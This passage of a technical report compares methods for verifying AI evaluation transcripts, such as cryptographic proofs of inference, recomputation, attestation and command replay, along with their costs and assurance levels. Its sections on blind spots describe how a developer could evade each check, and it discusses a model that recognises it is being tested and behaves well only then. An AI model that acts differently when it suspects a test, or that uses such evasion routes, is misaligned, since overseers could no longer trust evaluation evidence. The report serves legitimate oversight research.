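They don't cover all the software. Anthropic released a fast verifier written in C++ and a slow one written in Lean. The Lean verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem, and the two gave the same result on every proof in Anthropic's tests. That is good evidence that the C++ version is correct, but not a proof. An evaluator could use the fast verifier for routine work and the Lean one for a sample, or for any result the developer disputes.

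Nobody has formally verified the prover either. This matters less to the evaluator than to the developer, because a sound verifier should reject a false proof whatever program produced it, but a faulty prover might leak information about the weights. The zero-knowledge theorem also applies only to requests proved one at a time, as 凤凰网 reports, while the best speeds come from proving 24 together.

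People still have to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express the guarantees in the paper, because a computer can verify that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that it was the right theorem to prove. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all agree.

### The whole-number version of the model

FlashProve's proofs apply to a whole-number version of Maverick, which Anthropic derived from a 4-bit copy released by a third party. In one example, the floating-point model's output gave a boiling time of seven minutes, while the whole-number model's output gave eight. On two sets of text, the two models' top-rated tokens differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions.

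At the lower rate, if the differences were independent, a 100-token greedy reply from the ordinary model would match the whole-number version's reply in full less than once in 1,000 times. An honest developer then couldn't prove most of its replies under the strict rule. The evaluator would have to decide whether a failed proof was due to tampering or just different arithmetic, and a dishonest developer could always claim it was the arithmetic.

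Solberg proposes that the provider serve the whole-number model to its users, so that a proof covers exactly what ran. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B was noticeably less accurate, and its top-rated token matched the ordinary model's at only 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Those tests don't measure how often a model misbehaves, so a safety evaluator would need to test the whole-number version separately.

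Sable covers much more of each reply than FlashProve, but it doesn't keep the weights secret.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest models tested | 400 billion weights | About 32 billion weights |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Output checked | One token by default; whole replies by a looser rule | Every token, and whether the reply stopped correctly |
| Decoding | Greedy | Greedy, or sampling from a fixed seed |
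| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 21 seconds on one thread | 19 seconds on one core, for 4,096 tokens |

According to Solberg, about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. The evaluation in the worked case would reach that number if each of its 2,000 runs contained only ten replies and each reply needed its own proof. Sable is therefore suitable for open models, where an evaluator can also recompute the outputs directly. Its proof would still be useful to a reader who couldn't afford the hardware to run the model. Making a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in Sable's own software, so its overhead relative to ordinary use is not obviously lower than FlashProve's.

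Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next to avoid the whole-number version. It leaves the ordinary server unchanged, records its intermediate results and proves that a random sample of the steps was correct to within rounding. If at least half of the work is wrong, each random check has at least a 50% chance of finding an error. A prover could secretly retry until the sample missed the errors, so the design uses 105 checks for each of three kinds of work. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance of passing with that much wrong work would be less than one in a trillion.

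With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be tolerable for a customer checking whether a provider is saving money with a cheaper model, but it is a poor standard for the worked case, where changing 30 tokens could turn a run with the misbehaviour into one without it. Stricter thresholds need more checks, and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee. The main complete test used a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and its proof took about 450 seconds of GPU time.

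### What neither method checks

Recomputation and proofs both start from the records someone chooses to submit, so neither reveals withheld runs. Song notes that a proof also shows only that the provider has a valid trace, not which chips ran the computation. The developer could have produced that trace after the test was supposed to end.

Anthropic suggests that a provider could use FlashProve to show that a model had searched a software patch for at least a million tokens without finding a flaw. But if another search had found a flaw, the provider could choose not to prove that one, so the evaluator still needs its own count of the runs, or seeds it issued itself.

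A proof can also leave out part of a run. Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a genuine, shorter one. A developer could therefore cut a run off just before the misbehaviour and prove everything that remained. Sable prevents this within a single reply by also proving that the model stopped when it should have, but it doesn't show that the harness gave the agent its next turn.

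*False tool results* pass both recomputation and cryptographic proof because both treat them as input to the model. Suppose the agent checks whether a server is part of the test, and the harness wrongly returns yes. The claimed model did respond to that result, so its output matches on a rerun and the developer can prove that the model produced it. A dishonest developer could also edit a tool result after a bad run, restart the model from there and keep the clean continuation. Song lists the truth of tool outputs among the things FlashProve-Next does not protect, so the evaluator still has to replay the commands.

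Summaries made during compaction cause a similar problem, because they become input for everything that follows. FlashProve-Next doesn't cover them if another model wrote them. The evaluator could verify every later token and still not know whether a summary had left out an instruction.

*Hidden prompts* are harmless only if the check covers them. If the provider adds a system prompt, the verifier needs its full text to check an ordinary proof of the reply. Song's design lets the provider commit to a secret prompt, so outsiders can tell that it hasn't changed but can't read it. That would reassure a customer who wants consistent service, but an evaluator needs to know whether the secret prompt tells the model that it is being tested. The proof does not cover a prompt given to another model that helps prepare the input, such as the one writing the summaries.

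Finally, a proof about the tested model is not evidence about the deployed one. Meta could have proved that the experimental Maverick produced every answer attributed to it on LMArena and still released a different public version under almost the same name. To connect the two, the evaluator also needs outputs from the public service, with proofs that refer to the same commitment to the model's weights. Even then, each proof covers only one request, so the provider could use the committed weights for the requests it expects to have to prove and a different model for the rest. Users or evaluators should therefore wait until the provider has sent its replies before choosing which ones it must prove.

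## Costs and blind spots compared on one case

No single method secures all four properties of the record, so an evaluator has to combine several, chosen partly by cost.

### The price of computing

Renting an H100 on demand costs about $2 to $12 an hour, with a median near $3.39, according to Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), published by Akash, which rents out GPUs itself. Amazon charges $5.97 an hour for prepaid blocks of time, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

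At Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the 100 million output tokens in the worked case would cost about $5,800 in an enclave and $120 on a GPU, but those prices are for a model with only eight billion weights. Asad and Grunseid's model has 229 billion, so it is a better guide to the cost of a large model. Its 10.8 hours on eight GPUs, or about 86 GPU-hours, would cost about $1,040 even at $12 per GPU-hour. If a frontier model cost ten times as much to run, the total would be about $10,000. These figures exclude the cost of processing prompts and tool results.

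### Reading, recomputing and screening

The random sample of 277 runs suggested earlier for finding altered transcripts contains about 14 million tokens. Staff would need 690 hours to read it, which would cost $69,000 at an assumed $100 an hour.

Recomputing the same sample of 277 runs would take about 12 GPU-hours and cost less than $150. Recomputing all 2,000 runs would cost about $1,000, so sampling saves only about $900. If only one run were forged, the sample would include it only 14% of the time. Unless the developer limits time on the machine, the evaluator should recompute all the runs and use the sample for reading.

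Statistical screening of all 2,000 transcripts needs only an ordinary computer. Most of the effort goes into checking the transcripts it flags. If it flags 36, as in the earlier example with 20 forgeries, people will need about 90 hours to read them.

### An attested rerun

Attestation would require the developer to make 2,000 new runs on protected GPUs. Protection slows work like this by roughly 5% to 14%, which brings the cost for the 229-billion-weight model to between $1,100 and $1,200.

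Preparation is likely to cost more than the computing, because someone has to review the software and arrange a secure site. There is little experience with protected evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that OpenMined has tried them with Anthropic and AISI on H100s, but only on small systems that were not in production.

### Proving every output

Razzaq reports a rate of 110 tokens a second for FlashProve. At that rate, checking 100 million tokens would take about 250 GPU-hours and cost roughly $860. But most of the tokens counted in that rate were input tokens. At one output token per proof and 223 seconds per batch of 24 proofs, checking 100 million output tokens would take about 258,000 GPU-hours, or 29 years on one GPU, and cost about $875,000.

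Proving the tokens one at a time would cost even more, about $5.5 million at the 58.8 seconds per FlashProve proof cited in *Maverick* (2026). That paper describes a different checking system, unrelated to Meta's model of the same name. The evaluator would also need about 21 seconds to check each proof, or 67 years in total on one processor thread.

FlashProve's looser check of whole replies is far cheaper. At 39 reply tokens a second, it would take about 710 GPU-hours and cost $2,400.

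None of these totals is achievable today, because the runs are too long. FlashProve could prove the first 1,024 tokens of all 2,000 runs in about five GPU-hours, for $18, leaving at least 98% of the output unproved. Solberg puts the cost of a 16,384-token proof with Sable at 28 cents. If each run opened with a single reply of that length, proving all 2,000 openings would cost $560 and cover at most a third of the output. A 32,000-token sequence exhausted the GPU's memory.

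Progress has still been fast. *DiFR* cites an earlier system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, the worked case would take about 8,400 years.

Song suggests proving about 1% of responses to keep the cost down. This could deter a provider that cheats on thousands of requests every day. In the worked case, though, it would mean checking only 20 runs, with an 18% chance of catching at least one of the 20 forgeries.

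### The methods side by side

The money column covers only computing. It assumes the 229-billion-weight model, except for proofs, where it uses FlashProve's figures for Llama 4 Maverick. The staff times are rough guesses, apart from the 690 hours of reading.

| Method | Model identity | Integrity | Completeness | Faithfulness | Money | Staff time | Developer cooperation | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
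| Read 277 transcripts | No | Rarely | No | Partly | None | 690 hours | Files only | Ready |
| Screen all 2,000 statistically | Rarely | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Under $100 | 130 hours | Files only | Usable, but untested on transcripts |
| Match files to server and job logs | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Under $100 | 80 hours | All source logs | Ready |
| Compare answers after release | Partly | No | No | No | Under $100 | 20 hours | Same prompts and settings | Ready |
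| Replay tool commands | No | Tool results | No | Tool results | About $100 | 80 hours | Copy of the test environment | Ready for sealed tests |
| Make new runs with the evaluator's seeds | No | Yes | Mostly | No | $1,000 | 80 hours | New test on agreed terms | Ready, seldom used |
| Recompute all 2,000 | Yes | Model's text | No | No | $1,000 | 120 hours | Weights, seeds and raw reasoning | Feasible, rare |
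| Attested rerun | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes | Partly, with nonces | No | $1,100–1,200 | 200 hours | New test on protected machines | Feasible on one server, untried at this scale |
| Prove every output | Yes | Model's text | No | No | $875,000 | 200 hours | Proving software and a whole-number model | Impossible at this length |

Proofs, the most expensive method, secure no more properties than recomputation does, but the evaluator never needs the weights. If the developer will let an embedded evaluator load the weights on a machine inside the company, proofs add little for the evaluator, though the public could still check them.

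*Maverick* offers a compromise for new tests. The client uses the weights once to calculate short check values, deletes the weights, and uses the check values to verify the server's multiplications as replies arrive. The server does no extra work, but someone outside the developer's control has to handle the weights first.

### Four hard examples

Suppose a wrong line in a configuration file caused all 2,000 runs to use last month's checkpoint, and nobody noticed. The server log may show which weights the server loaded, and a developer that made an honest mistake would have no reason to alter it. Screening the transcripts would probably miss the error, because they would all look alike.

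Recomputation would detect the swap even if the two checkpoints were very similar. If they picked the same token 98% of the time, a run of 50,000 tokens would have about 1,000 mismatches, compared with about 50 without the swap. Attestation would reveal the wrong weights in a new test.

If someone picked the wrong checkpoint before the developer committed to it, recomputation, attestation and proofs would all miss the mistake, because they would confirm only that the outputs came from the committed weights. To catch it, the evaluator would need to get the hash of the weights that users receive, or compare answers after release.

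Suppose the model misbehaved twice in the first 2,000 runs, and the developer discarded that batch and reported a second batch of 2,000 that happened to be clean. Every transcript in the second batch would pass recomputation, attestation and proof. The job scheduler's list might reveal the discarded batch by showing 4,000 jobs, if nobody had edited it.

New runs with the evaluator's seeds don't depend on that list. If the model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, another 2,000 runs have an 86% chance of including at least one failure, and 3,000 runs, which cost about $1,560, have a 95% chance. The new runs would correct the estimate that the hidden batch distorted, though they wouldn't show that the developer had hidden it. The evaluator should use the system prompt that users will get, in case the developer changed it between batches.

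Suppose the harness reported success for commands that had timed out. Recomputation, attestation and proofs would not detect the error. Screening might reveal that a file the agent had supposedly created was missing from a later listing.

Replaying the commands is more reliable. If each run contains 100 commands that take ten seconds each, replaying all 2,000 runs takes about 556 machine-hours, which costs about $106 at the $0.19 an hour that Schnabl and colleagues paid for a four-core machine. The evaluator could start with a sample. If the bug affected one run in 20, replaying 59 runs would have a 95% chance of finding it. Replay works much worse for commands that used live websites, since the sites may have changed.

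In this case, the model recognised that it was being tested. The right model ran, the files are complete and unaltered, and the commands and results are accurate. None of the methods in the table can show that the model would have behaved differently with real users.

The evaluator can calculate how much the evidence might weaken. Suppose the model suspected a test in 29% of runs, the share Anthropic found for Mythos Preview in behavioural tests, and always behaved well when it did. Only 1,420 runs would then be informative, and the bound would weaken from one failure in 670 runs to about one in 475. If the model suspected a test in 90% of runs, the bound would be about one in 67. Both figures assume that the model is equally likely to suspect a test whether or not it has an opportunity to misbehave. If it is most suspicious when it has such an opportunity, even a low rate of suspicion could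 make the whole batch uninformative.

Better evidence would have to come from outside the record. An embedded evaluator could examine the model's internal activity for signs that it suspects it is being tested, compare the tests with transcripts of its ordinary work inside the company, or make the tasks more realistic and see whether its behaviour changes.

### The cheapest useful combination

For a new test, the best value is probably to combine four methods:

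- The developer commits to the weights and harness, and the evaluator issues the seeds for 2,000 runs.
- The evaluator recomputes every run on a machine it controls.
- It replays the tool commands, or runs the harness itself so that it doesn't need to.
- An AI reader searches all the transcripts, with planted cases to measure what it misses, and people read the ones it flags.

Computing for the 229-billion-weight model would cost about $3,000, including up to $1,000 for the AI reader. The work might take 380 hours, or $38,000 at $100 an hour. This combination would catch the false tool results, expose a swap made after the commitment, and prevent a hidden batch from distorting the estimate. It would leave test recognition largely unsolved.

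An evaluator that receives only the finished files has fewer options. It can screen them, request the source logs and ask for new runs. If the developer refuses to provide anything else, spending more money on examining the files will add very little.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An evaluator also has to tell readers how much to trust its conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Higher levels rely less on the company's own statements and cover more of the company. The last column of the table applies these levels to the worked case. The cost estimates are rough.

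| Level | Length and cost | What it should detect | What it can miss | Methods for the worked case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Any intentional concealment | The evaluator's own API tests; screening of the files |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed systems | A repeated sample of runs; source logs; comparison of the tested and deployed models |
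| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties | Full recomputation; evaluator's seeds; live logs; compute accounting |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Attestation or proofs; tamper-evident logs; inspected hardware; several independent teams |

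In the worked case as handed over, the evaluator can't query the model, so the evaluation doesn't reach even AAL-1. Access and staff are much harder to obtain than computing. The $3,000 of computing in the combination above is about 1% of the cost of the cheapest AAL-1 audit, so computing costs don't explain why evaluations stay at the lower levels.

Brundage and colleagues said that AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by early to mid-2026. The embedded assessments that METR and Apollo Research began in the second half of the year resemble AAL-2 in length and in their access to staff and internal records. They do not meet AAL-3, which requires that auditors have authority to examine any system or decision, that someone other than the audited company fund the audit, and that an oversight body receive the unredacted reports.

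The paper suggests that, with significant investment, AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. The AAL-4 date looks optimistic because AAL-4 depends partly on hardware attestation, which the TEE.fail attack defeated cheaply. AAL-4 is also supposed to detect fairly small hidden jobs, but an extra evaluation batch may take only seconds. The paper's other measures, such as unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers who report unaccounted computing, may be more useful against hidden batches because they don't depend on measuring every second of work.

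The levels describe confidence in a company as a whole, so an evaluator could verify all 2,000 runs to a very high standard and still know little about the developer's other models. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of overlooking those models "portfolio blindness". A company might submit its best-behaved model for testing while its own staff use a less restricted version with access to more of the company's systems.
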